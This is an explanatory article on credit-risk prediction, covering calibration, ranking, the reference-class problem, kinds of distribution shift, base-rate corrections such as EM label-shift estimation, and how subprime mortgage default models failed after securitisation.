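# Predicting risk for groups with little data and under changing base rates

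## What does a risk estimate claim, and what does it rest on?

A risk model is a formula that estimates the probability of some event from recorded facts about a person. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will default, that is, fail to repay a loan as agreed. Hospitals use them to predict illness, and courts to predict reoffending. These models are built from past cases, so their estimates can be wrong when a person is unlike those cases, or when the event has become more or less common since then.

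*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines an estimated risk as the probability of the event among individuals with the same predictor values. If a model gives a loan applicant a 20% chance of default, this means that about 20 in 100 past borrowers whose income, debts and payment history matched hers defaulted. The 20% is not how often she herself defaults, because she will either repay this loan or not, and only once.

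The statistician Philip Dawid makes the same point about a man called Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying within a year. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid selects a few variables, such as age, sex and smoking, and takes the death rate among people who match Sam on all of them. Choosing different variables changes "Sam's risk", even though nothing about Sam is different. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, extends this to every probability, including casino odds. Someone first decides which facts to keep, then applies a rule that turns them into a number. The usual odds at roulette come from ignoring everything except the symmetry of the wheel. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the outcome better than those odds allow, and used it successfully in casinos.

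Reading the 20% as a frequency works best when the model uses only a few coarse features. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that such features sort people into a small number of types, and one can count outcomes within each type. Once the features include a borrower's online transactions and browsing data, every record is unique, so there is no group of identical records in which to count outcomes. The 20% then depends on an assumption that borrowers with similar records have similar risks. Checking the estimate requires a larger group, such as everyone the model scored at about 20%.

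### How a model arrives at the number

A risk estimate is built from features and a recorded outcome. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) audits loans from the American platform LendingClub. The features describe each loan and borrower, and include the credit score and the ratio of debt to income. The outcome is whether the loan ended in default, which is known only for applicants whom the lender approved. This limitation is called selective labels.

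Fitting connects the features to the outcome. In logistic regression, one of the three model types in the audit, the probability of default *p* follows from a weighted sum of the features:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

The fitting procedure looks for the values of *a* and the *b*s that make the observed defaults and repayments most probable. The intercept *a* sets the general level of risk, and each *b* sets how much one feature raises or lowers a borrower's risk from that level. The other two model types replace the weighted sum with many branching rules.

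The inputs to the formula are nearly always hard information. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, use the term for facts that people record as numbers and that mean the same thing to every reader, so that one person can collect them and another can decide. Soft information depends on its context and on who gathered it. A loan officer can show a third party that a borrower paid every bill on time, but cannot document in the same way that the borrower is honest. There is no sharp line between the two kinds. A bank can have its officers score honesty on a scale, but the score is hard information only if every officer means the same thing by a 3. In the nineteenth century, American credit bureaus similarly condensed the opinions of local merchants, lawyers and bankers into two ratings that distant sellers could buy. Converting soft information this way loses some of the context, and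 a model has no access to information that stays soft.

Shoeibi and colleagues fitted their models to 107,843 loans from 2013 and tested them on 26,961 held-back loans from the same year. This kind of test can show whether a model has fitted accidents of its training cases instead of a pattern that recurs. Because all the loans came from the same year and platform, it could not show how 2013 borrowers differ from others. The default rate was 15.6% in both sets of 2013 loans, but 23.3% among the 2016 loans in the same dataset. Likewise, a good result on salaried borrowers is evidence about the self-employed only if there is already reason to think the two groups behave alike.

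### Calibration and ranking

Risk estimates can be judged on two different properties, calibration and ranking accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it assigns a 20% risk will default. Ranking accuracy is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

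The invented example below has four groups of 100 borrowers. Model A is calibrated, and model B doubles every one of its estimates.

| Group | Borrowers who default | Risk from model A | Risk from model B | Rank in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 100 | 5% | 10% | Safest |
| 2 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 20% | Second |
| 3 | 20 of 100 | 20% | 40% | Third |
| 4 | 40 of 100 | 40% | 80% | Riskiest |
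| All | 75 of 400 | 75 defaults expected | 150 defaults expected | AUC 0.74 in both |

Every probability from model B is wrong, but its AUC is the same as model A's because doubling every probability doesn't change the ranking. A lender that funds the 200 safest applicants would choose the same people with either model. But a lender that accepts anyone with a predicted risk below 15% would accept groups 1 and 2 with model A and only group 1 with model B, and a lender that uses model B to set interest rates would charge everyone too much because the model overestimates their risk.

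In Höltgen's general form of calibration, predictions *p*ᵢ for a set of people are calibrated if their sum equals the number of events that occur, Σ*p*ᵢ = Σ*y*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. A lender with 1,000 equal loans, each with a predicted default risk of 20%, can then plan for 200 defaults without knowing which borrowers will default. If the loans differ in size, the predictions need to be calibrated among loans with the same amount at stake. If defaults cluster in the large loans, a lender whose estimates are calibrated only over the whole portfolio can lose far more than it planned for.

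Calibration alone is a weak demand, however. A model that gave all 400 borrowers in the table the average risk of 18.75% would be calibrated and would have an AUC of 0.5. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains every second day. These forecasts match the overall frequency of rain, but they fail once someone checks the odd-numbered days separately. Dawid therefore develops a much stricter standard, under which the forecasts must match the frequencies in every subset of days that one could pick out using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

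### Three ways a population can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the population a model learned from and the one it is used on. The usual classification has three types. Here *x* stands for a borrower's recorded features and *y* for the outcome.

In a covariate shift, the mix of applicants, P(*x*), changes, while the risk of a person with given features, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Suppose a lender starts advertising to students. Many more applicants are now 22-year-olds with little income, but a 22-year-old with a given record is as likely to repay as before. The old estimates remain good wherever the old data included enough similar applicants. Where it didn't, the model has to extrapolate. This often happens for applicants with thin files, whose credit records are too short to provide much information.

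In a label shift, the base rate, P(*y*), changes, but defaulters and non-defaulters each have the same mix of characteristics as before, so P(*x*|*y*) stays the same. For example, rising living costs might double the number of borrowers who default, while the mix of incomes, debts and late payments among defaulters stays the same as in earlier years. By Bayes' rule, every borrower's odds of default then rise by the same factor, so one adjustment to the model's intercept can correct all the estimates.

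In a concept shift, the risk that goes with a given set of recorded features changes. Suppose hotel managers used to repay as reliably as teachers with the same income and debts. Then a travel ban empties the hotels, and many of the managers begin to default, though their files look the same as a month earlier. A label shift also changes the risk of people with the same features, so the definitions overlap. But a label shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, while a concept shift can raise the hotel managers' odds of default and leave the teachers' unchanged, which changes the ranking as well.

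The change in the LendingClub loans between 2013 and 2016 looks most like a label shift. When Shoeibi and colleagues applied models fitted to 2013 loans to the 2016 loans, the AUC was 0.62 to 0.66, about the same as the 0.61 to 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans. These values are low, so the models ranked borrowers poorly in both years. The predicted probabilities for 2016 were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, and shifting the intercept removed between 64% and 93% of that error. Models fitted to the 2016 loans ranked borrowers only slightly better, raising the AUC by 0.008 to 0.016, which is evidence against a large change in how the features related to the outcome.

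Nobody can tell from these data why the default rate rose. The dataset leaves out loans that were still running when data collection ended. Because a default can close a loan early, the default rate in the most recent years may be too high, as some good loans had not finished and were left out. The audit also does not rule out a modest concept shift, meaning a change in the relation between features and outcome. When Shoeibi and colleagues introduced artificial changes of this kind, only the strongest, which altered 9.2% of the outcomes, stood out clearly, and only with one of the three model types. The intercept correction used the 2016 default rate, which a lender could not have known when making the 2016 loans.

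### Chance and lack of data

An estimate that an applicant has a 20% risk of default can be uncertain in two ways. Even if exactly 20% of borrowers with her record default, we don't know whether she will be one of them. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and data on more borrowers of the same kind does not reduce it. The 20% may also be a poor estimate of the true frequency, which is epistemic uncertainty. If it comes from 25 similar borrowers, of whom 5 defaulted, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 36%. With 2,500 similar borrowers and the same default rate, it runs from about 18% to 22%.

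Larger samples do not remove all epistemic uncertainty either. Barreñada and colleagues used thousands of models to estimate the risk of cancer for each of 100 patients with an ovarian tumour. When they refitted one modelling procedure to different random samples, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 0.22 on average with 400 cases per sample and 0.04 with 10,000. When they also varied the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the training data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö), the span with 10,000 cases per sample was 0.39 on average and 0.99 for one patient. Average AUC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 throughout, so the usual measure of quality did not reveal the disagreement between estimates.

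The size of that spread depends on which variations one includes, and the large samples were synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients. But the study used the same six predictors in every model, and varying them would probably have widened the spread. For a lender, a narrow margin of error around the 20% usually covers only chance variation in the sample, not the analyst's choices or any difference between the lender's past borrowers and its new ones.

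The boundary between chance and ignorance also depends on what someone has recorded. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, with no feasible way of telling them apart. The best possible estimate is then 50% for everyone, and no observer with limited computing power could distinguish this world from one where each outcome is a coin toss. If someone recorded a new feature that separated the two halves, the apparent chance would turn out to have been missing information.

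### One borrower, many groups

If new features can change the risk, it matters which features define the group. One person belongs to many groups with different base rates, and we cannot tell from the data which group to use. This is the reference-class problem, which goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% based on all attendees, 10% based on Scouts and 33% based on Canadians. Narrowing the group to Canadian Boy Scouts, the natural next step, doesn't help because Alfred is the only one. The loan applicant is in the same position if she is, say, a self-employed translator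 who owns her home. Translators may default often and homeowners rarely, and the lender may never have lent to a translator who owns a home.

A narrower group resembles the applicant more closely but contains fewer people, until it contains only her. Fitting a model does not solve this problem. As Roth and Tolbert observe, it amounts to finding groupings automatically, and a model with different features will find different ones. Stern (2010), a physician in cardiovascular medicine, writes in the review *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that it is well documented that valid methods can give very different risks for the same person. Calibration does not determine which group to use either. According to *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), unless prediction is perfect, every person belongs both to groups in which the scores are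 calibrated and to groups in which they are not. The applicant's 20% risk estimate could be right for all borrowers with her score, but too low for the self-employed among them and too high for the homeowners.

Dawid finds a sense in which a risk can be unique. If two forecasters use the same information, and both match the observed frequencies in every subset of cases that this information can pick out, their forecasts must agree in the long run. But this result requires an unlimited run of cases, and such forecasts are typically impossible to compute. A forecaster with different information can also arrive at a different risk and be equally right.

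Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about predictions made in bulk. They rely on the fact, also noted in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), that although one person's probability can't be measured, an analyst can measure the average in a large group and reject a model that gets it wrong. Suppose one model gives 5,000 applicants a 10% chance of default and another gives them 30%. If 1,400 of them default, the rate is 28%, so the first model is wrong about this group and the analyst can correct it. Repeating this removes the large disagreements, so two models that have both been tested and corrected as needed cannot differ much about a large share of the population.

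The argument seems right, and it does not conflict with the spread that Barreñada and colleagues found, since 100 patients are far too few to settle such disputes. But it requires many outcomes from the people whose risk is in dispute, under the conditions in which the lender will use the model. Those outcomes do not exist yet for self-employed translators with a house, or for anyone in the first month of a travel ban.

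## What happens to the estimate when the base rate changes?

A model's estimates of default risk will be too low if default becomes more common after the model is trained, and too high if it becomes rarer. If the change is a label shift, a lender can calculate the correct estimates from the old ones and the base rates before and after the change, without refitting the model.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule and is simplest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% risk corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. With *D* for default, *R* for repayment and *x* for the recorded features, Bayes' rule is:

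P(*D*|*x*) / P(*R*|*x*) = [P(*x*|*D*) / P(*x*|*R*)] × [P(*D*) / P(*R*)]

On the left are the odds that a borrower with features *x* defaults. They equal the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common those features are among defaulters than among repayers, times the odds that correspond to the base rate. A label shift leaves P(*x*|*D*) and P(*x*|*R*) unchanged, so dividing the equation for the new population by the one for the old population cancels the likelihood ratio:

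new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Suppose a model trained on loans with a 5% default rate estimates an applicant's risk of default at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The old base-rate odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. If only 1% of borrowers now default, the new base-rate odds are 0.0101, so the applicant's odds fall to 0.25 × 0.0101/0.0526 = 0.048, a risk of about 4.6%. If 10% now default, her odds rise to 0.528, a risk of about 34.5%.

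| Estimate from the model (5% default) | Corrected, if 1% default | Corrected, if 10% default |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 19.0% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 34.5% |
| 50% | 16.1% | 67.9% |

When the base rate doubles from 5% to 10%, everyone's odds rise by a factor of 2.11. Doubling the probabilities instead would turn a 60% risk into an impossible 120%. In a logistic regression, the correction adds the logarithm of 2.11, about 0.75, to the intercept. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, notes that this correction is popular in credit risk and that statisticians have known the logistic regression version since at least 1979.

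Applicants rank in the same order in every column of the table, because multiplying all odds by the same factor cannot move one applicant past another. The AUC also stays the same, because the mix of applicants within each group, defaulters and repayers, has not changed. Tasche points out that this gives a partial test, since a change in the true AUC rules out a pure label shift. Some other measures of ranking depend on the base rate. In the LendingClub loans, Shoeibi and colleagues found that one model's average precision, which reflects how many of the highest-scored borrowers default, rose from 0.24 on 2013 loans to 0.36 on 2016 loans. Its AUC hardly moved, so the model looked better mainly because a larger share of borrowers defaulted.

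### A lender that keeps its old cut-off

The correction changes which applicants a lender approves if the lender uses a fixed cut-off, but not if it always approves a fixed share of applicants. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with an estimate of 10% or more. Once the base rate has doubled, an applicant with an uncorrected estimate of just under 10% has a real risk of nearly 19%. To keep the real limit at 10%, the lender would have to reject everyone whose uncorrected estimate is 5% or more. If the base rate instead fell to 1%, the lender could accept applicants with uncorrected estimates of up to about 37%, and keeping the old cut-off would turn away many people who meet its standard.

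The lender would see little sign of the problem in its rejection rate. Suppose it once approved all 10,000 applicants in a trial period to see how each kind of applicant repaid, and 500 defaulted. The model had estimated a default risk of 10% or more for 300 of the defaulters (60%) and 1,425 of the 9,500 repayers (15%). With the 10% cut-off in place, the lender would have rejected these 1,725 people and approved the other 8,275, of whom 200 (2.4%) defaulted.

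If the base rate doubles while the two percentages stay the same, 10,000 new applicants will include 1,000 future defaulters and 9,000 future repayers. The cut-off rejects 600 of the defaulters and 1,350 of the repayers. The lender therefore rejects 1,950 people instead of 1,725, which could easily look like ordinary variation. But 400 of the 8,050 people it approves will default, so the default rate on its loans doubles to 5.0%.

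### Estimating the new base rate before anyone defaults

The correction requires the new base rate, which lenders can't observe right away because loans can take months or years to go bad. Lenders often have a forecast from elsewhere. According to Tasche, the forecast is sometimes deliberately pessimistic, because a regulator demands caution or the bank is testing how it would fare in a recession. A lender can also track the economy's effect on defaults with an index, as the American lending platform Upstart does.

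Without a forecast, the lender can estimate the new base rate from the new applicants' features. Under a label shift, a higher base rate means that more applicants resemble past defaulters, and the size of that increase indicates the new rate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a way to do this with any model, even a badly calibrated one. The lender splits its past cases in two, fits the model to one half, and uses the other half to build a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model's classification agrees with the real outcome. It then runs the model on the new cases and calculates which base rate would produce the resulting classifications.

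For two classes the method needs only one equation. If the model flags 60% of defaulters and 15% of repayers, and the base rate is *q*, the share of applicants it flags is 0.60*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*). Solving for *q* gives:

*q* = (share flagged − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15)

The lender in the example now flags 1,950 of 10,000 applicants, or 19.5%, so *q* = 0.045/0.45 = 10%. The lender can put 10% into the formula for the odds. Lipton and colleagues instead refit the model, weighting each past case by the new frequency of its outcome divided by its old frequency. Here past defaulters would get a weight of 0.10/0.05 = 2 and past repayers a weight of 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.95.

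Dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any error in the flagged share. If we treat the 60% and 15% as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate with 1,000 new applicants runs from about 4.5% to 15.5%, which includes the old base rate. With 10,000 applicants, it runs from about 8.3% to 11.7%. A model that flagged 30% of defaulters and 20% of repayers would multiply the error by ten, and the base rate couldn't be estimated from a model that flagged both groups equally often. Chance can also make the estimate negative, in which case analysts set it to zero.

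These problems are worst when one outcome is rare in the training data, as default usually is. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) tested the method on product reviews and found occasional very large errors when only 2% of the training cases belonged to one class. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the method divided by a number smaller than 0.05.

Selective labels add a difficulty. Most lenders have never had a trial period in which they approved everyone, so their 60% and 15% figures describe only people who passed the approval rules of the time. Lenders can fairly compare these people with new borrowers who passed the same rules, but not with all applicants.

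Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the estimated probabilities themselves instead of a yes-or-no flag. Their procedure is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the outcomes of the new loans:

1. Take the old base rate as the first guess.
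2. Correct the model's original estimate for every new applicant, using the current guess in the odds formula.
3. Average the corrected estimates, and take the average as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Each round adjusts the guessed base rate to make the observed mix of applicants more probable. Suppose the lender in the example assigns only two risk levels, 17.4% for flagged applicants and 2.4% for the rest. With 19.5% of applicants flagged, the average estimate is 5.3%, slightly above the old base rate of 5%. Correcting each applicant's estimate for a base rate of 5.3% raises the average to 5.7%, and the next round raises it to 6.0%. After about 40 rounds, the guess is within 0.1 percentage points of 10%, which is also the answer from the confusion matrix. The guess rises slowly because two risk levels separate defaulters from repayers poorly.

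Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods using small neural networks trained on equal numbers of cases from two classes. On three medical datasets in which one class made up 20% of the new cases, EM estimated that share at 18.0%, 24.6% and 24.8%, while the confusion-matrix method gave 26.2%, 21.5% and 31.3%. On the diabetes data, correcting with the EM estimate raised the share of correct classifications from 67% to 76%, and correcting with the true base rate would have raised it to 78%. In another of their experiments, correcting when the base rate had not changed slightly lowered accuracy, so they also give a statistical test of whether it has changed. They created the shift by leaving out cases from one class, so the results show how the methods perform when the label-shift assumption holds.

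### What newer work has added

EM requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated for the old population, but those of modern neural networks often are not. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) showed that EM outperformed confusion-matrix methods on a range of datasets when the model was first recalibrated with a separate adjustment for each class. Saerens and colleagues had worried that EM might stop at a local maximum that was not the global one. The paper ruled this out by proving that the function EM maximises is concave.

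*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why EM does better. The confusion-matrix method treats an applicant with an 11% risk and one with a 60% risk alike if both are above the cutoff, so it discards information that EM uses. The lending example had only two risk levels, so there was nothing to discard and the methods agreed. In experiments on artificial data and images, EM's squared error was up to ten times lower. The paper also proves that EM's estimate approaches the true base rate as data accumulate, provided that the model is calibrated and its confusion matrix would let the confusion-matrix method work too.

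Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, reported lower errors than EM on two standard image collections, across several shift sizes and calibration methods. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) extends the theory from base rates to other averages in the new population.

Most methods need a batch of new cases with one common base rate, but a lender's applicants arrive one at a time, and the rate may drift as they do. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) addresses this setting. Lipton and colleagues had already noted that looking back over more months provides more cases and so a steadier estimate, but a more outdated one. The lender above needs thousands of applicants to distinguish 5% from 10%, so it might not learn of a sudden downturn until long after the downturn began.

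### When the new defaulters look different

All of these methods assume that defaulters still look like past defaulters. The assumption is most plausible when the outcome causes the features. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, more patients have pneumonia during an outbreak, but the disease produces the same shadows on an X-ray as before. In lending, the features mostly cause the outcome, since low income and heavy debts contribute to default. A recession can also raise people's debts while reducing their ability to repay. As Lipton and colleagues note, when something unobserved affects both the features and the outcome, neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly.

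The trouble is that different kinds of shift can produce the same applicants. Return to the lender that now gives 1,950 of 10,000 applicants an estimate of 10% or more, up from 1,725. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Default rate, estimates of 10% or more | Default rate, estimates below 10% | Default rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 17.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Label shift | 30.8% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
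| Covariate shift | 17.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Concept shift | 17.4% | 8.2% | 10.0% |

In the covariate shift, slightly more people with poor records applied, and the model's estimates are still right. In the concept shift, a travel ban has hurt hotel managers with good records. The lender sees the same files in all three cases. Both estimation methods would report a base rate of 10%, nearly double the true rate in the covariate shift.

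The correction can fail even when the lender knows the true base rate. Suppose a reliable forecast puts it at 10%, but the change is the concept shift. The correction then produces the estimates in the label-shift row. For applicants with poor records, it raises the estimate from 17.4%, which was right, to 30.8%. For applicants with good records, it gives 5.0% when the truth is 8.2%. The lender would overcharge the people whose risk had not changed and undercharge the group that includes the hotel managers. The correction fails because the new defaulters look different from past ones. Only 34% of them had estimates of 10% or more, compared with 60% of past defaulters.

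A concept shift may also leave the applications unchanged. If the same kinds of people apply in the first month of the travel ban as in the month before, the lender still flags 17.25% of them, and both methods return the old base rate of 5%, whatever the real rate is.

Applicants' features can sometimes rule out a label shift. Under a label shift, the new applicants must be a mix of past defaulters and past repayers. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the past cases to match the estimated base rate, then comparing their features with those of the new applicants. A large mismatch means that the label shift assumption is wrong, but a match doesn't prove it right, since the concept shift in the table would pass the same test. Garg and colleagues point out more generally that several assumptions can fit the same observations but require different actions.

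In one example, Tasche took a model from a population with a 1% default rate and corrected it for a population with a 5% rate and a deliberately very different mix of scores. The label-shift formula produced estimates that averaged 6% instead of 5%. They also implied that the model's AUC had risen from 0.80 in the old population to 0.93, an improvement that nothing in the example justified. Other corrections matched the 5% average, and some also kept the AUC at 0.80, but their risk estimates for individual borrowers differed. Tasche concludes that a target base rate does not determine a unique correction without a further assumption, and he argues that an unchanged AUC is often a reasonable one.

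González and colleagues measured how much error a wrong assumption about the type of shift can cause. They trained models on Amazon reviews to estimate what share of a new set of reviews was favourable. When that share differed from the training share by 50 percentage points and the label-shift assumption held, EM was off by 2 to 3 points on average, while averaging the model's uncorrected probabilities was off by 16. They then trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, with half of the reviews favourable in both. EM was off by 20 points, because it treated the difference in vocabulary as a difference in the share of favourable reviews. The uncorrected average was off by only 6.5. González and colleagues know of no general way to identify which type of shift has occurred, and none of the methods they tested was accurate under all of them.

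The lender therefore needs some outcomes from the new conditions, though not many, to tell which row of the table applies. Among 200 borrowers with estimates of 10% or more, the lender would expect about 62 defaults under a label shift and about 35 under the concept shift. Waiting for those defaults causes the delay that the estimation methods were meant to avoid, although early missed payments may provide a hint.

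### A subgroup with its own base rate

The same formula may also work for adjusting a prediction to a person's group. Suppose 5% of all borrowers default but 10% of translators do, and a model with no information on occupation gives one translator a 20% risk. If we treat translators as a new population with a base rate of 10%, the formula raises that translator's risk to 34.5%. Whether this adjustment is right depends on why translators default more often.

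For a member of group *g*, Bayes' rule gives:

P(*D*|*x*,*g*) / P(*R*|*x*,*g*) = [P(*x*|*D*,*g*) / P(*x*|*R*,*g*)] × [P(*D*|*g*) / P(*R*|*g*)]

The correction uses the group's own base rate but keeps the likelihood ratio from the whole population. This is valid if translators who default have the same kinds of files as other defaulters, and translators who repay have the same kinds of files as other repayers. The extra risk then comes from something that isn't in the files, such as contracts that can end without notice.

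Musicians might also default at about 10%, but for reasons that are plain in their files, such as irregular income and high card balances. In that case a musician is no riskier than anyone else with the same file, and the model has already raised her estimate because of those features. Applying the correction would count the same risk twice. With the lender's two risk levels, the groups compare as follows:

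| | Translators | Musicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share with estimates of 10% or more | 19.5% | 50% |
| Average estimate before correction | 5.3% | 9.9% |
| Actual default rate | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Average estimate after correction | 10.0% | 17.7% |

The uncorrected model is exactly right on average for musicians, and the correction almost doubles the predicted number of defaults. Tasche likewise notes that covariate shift in general requires, in principle, no change to the model.

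Judging by the table, it is safer for the lender to compare the group's actual default rate with the model's average estimate for that group than with the base rate for everyone. The lender then multiplies every member's odds of default by the factor that makes the average estimate equal the actual rate. This factor is 2.11 for translators and 1 for musicians, and it would fall in between for a group whose files reflect part of the extra risk. If the model already includes occupation as a feature, the factor should be close to 1 for any occupation with plenty of past borrowers.

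Real groups can resemble the musicians. Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on 2013 LendingClub loans for consolidating debts, 16.4% of which defaulted, and applied the models to loans for paying off credit cards, 13.2% of which defaulted. Models trained on the credit-card loans did only slightly better, with a mean squared error 0.0003 lower on average. Estimates that were too high by the full 3.2-point difference in default rates would have raised the error by about 0.001. This suggests that the features accounted for part of the difference between the groups. The evidence is weak because the credit-card models had only a third as many loans to learn from.

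Correcting for several groups can also count the same risk twice. If most translators are self-employed, and 10% of the self-employed default as well, multiplying the odds by 2.11 for each group would raise the applicant's risk from 20% to 53%, even though both factors may reflect the same unstable income. The lender would do better to find one factor for self-employed translators by comparing estimates with outcomes among them. But if it has lent to only 50 of them, and 5 defaulted, the data are compatible with a default rate from about 3% to 22%. That range includes both the 5.3% that the model predicts for translators and the 10% that would justify the correction.

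## How have risk models failed when conditions changed?

One of the best-documented failures of default models involved American subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. After 2000, lenders made many more of these loans and sold most of them to investors, a practice called securitisation. Rating agencies valued the resulting securities with statistical models of default, which greatly underestimated how many borrowers would stop paying. Rajan, Seru and Vig built a similar model to find out why in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009).

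They fitted a logistic regression to about 268,000 loans from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs included the credit score, the interest rate, the loan-to-value ratio (the loan amount divided by the home's value) and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. They then used the model, unchanged, to predict what share of later loans would default within two years.

| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error in percentage points |
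|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The model's inputs suggested that borrowers were becoming safer. Predicted defaults almost halved between 2001 and 2004, partly because the average credit score rose from 611 to 639, but actual defaults fell only slightly and then rose sharply. The actual rate for 2006 is probably too low, because the data end in May 2008, before the later loans from that year were two years old.

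As a placebo test, Rajan and colleagues checked whether a default model would do as badly on later loans in years when lenders still kept most of their loans. They fitted a model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and predicted defaults for 1999, then added the 1999 loans and predicted defaults for 2000. The predictions were too low by only 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, and neither error was statistically distinguishable from zero. For fully documented loans, the errors were about zero and 1.8 points.

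### What the mortgage lenders stopped asking

Rajan and colleagues trace the failure to a change in who bears the loss. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to interview the borrower, ask whether her job is secure and check whether the appraiser has inflated the home's value. An investor who buys the loan can't verify this soft information, so he pays the same price for any two loans with the same credit score, loan-to-value ratio and other recorded facts. A lender that sells its loans therefore gains nothing by paying for these checks, and stops doing them. Lenders securitised about 30% of subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

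Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% risk of default, while 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 50% risk. A loan officer who can tell them apart in an interview approves only the 80, and 4 of them (5%) default. A lender without such an officer approves the same 100 applicants, and 14 default. But a model fitted to the first lender's loans predicts a 5% risk for anyone with this file, because its training data include only people who passed an interview that was not recorded in the file.

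If this explanation is right, interest rates should have come to depend more on hard information, and they did. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14% in 2000 and 50% in 2006 (measured by the R² of a regression). The spread of interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score also shrank, by about 7% a year for scores below 600 and 2.5% a year for higher scores.

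This narrowing is evidence against another explanation, that cheaper funding led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. Such lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more, which would have made interest rates vary more. The published version of the study, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased.

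The explanation also implies that errors should be largest where soft information matters most. Errors were indeed larger for borrowers with low credit scores. Among 2006 loans, the error was about 8 percentage points larger when the score was 70 points lower. This is weak evidence because a label shift would also raise high risks by more percentage points than low ones.

Comparing loans by documentation is more convincing. An interview could uncover less about borrowers who had documented their job, income and assets. Rajan and colleagues refitted their model each year, separately for loans with full documentation and loans with little. The two groups had similar errors for 2001 and 2002 loans, but by 2006 the model's predictions were 20.1 points too low for borrowers with little documentation and 9.8 points too low for those with full documentation. Both kinds of loan were concentrated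 in largely the same zip codes, so local job losses and house prices should have affected them about equally, unless borrowers with little documentation were more vulnerable to them.

### How much was due to house prices

Falling house prices contributed greatly to the model's errors on loans from 2005 and 2006. They can't account for the errors on earlier loans, because the national price index did not drop below its level of two years before until August 2007. Refitting the model each year with all earlier loans cut the error from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans. When Rajan and colleagues also gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no lender could have known, the errors fell to 4.9 and 6.1 points.

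Controlling for house prices therefore removed roughly half of the error that remained after yearly refitting. The error still left was a third of the original model's error for 2005 and a quarter for 2006.

The study has stronger evidence that something unrecorded about borrowers got worse than that lenders stopped asking questions. Rajan and colleagues could not observe soft information, all the loans in their data had been securitised, and they had no figures on how much each lender sold. Their evidence linking the change to loan sales comes from the timing and from which borrowers the model got most wrong.

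This was mainly a concept shift. If a lender had known the new default rate, the base-rate correction would have fixed the average estimate but not the difference between borrowers with and without documentation. The lender also could not have inferred the new rate from borrowers' files, because they would have suggested fewer defaults.

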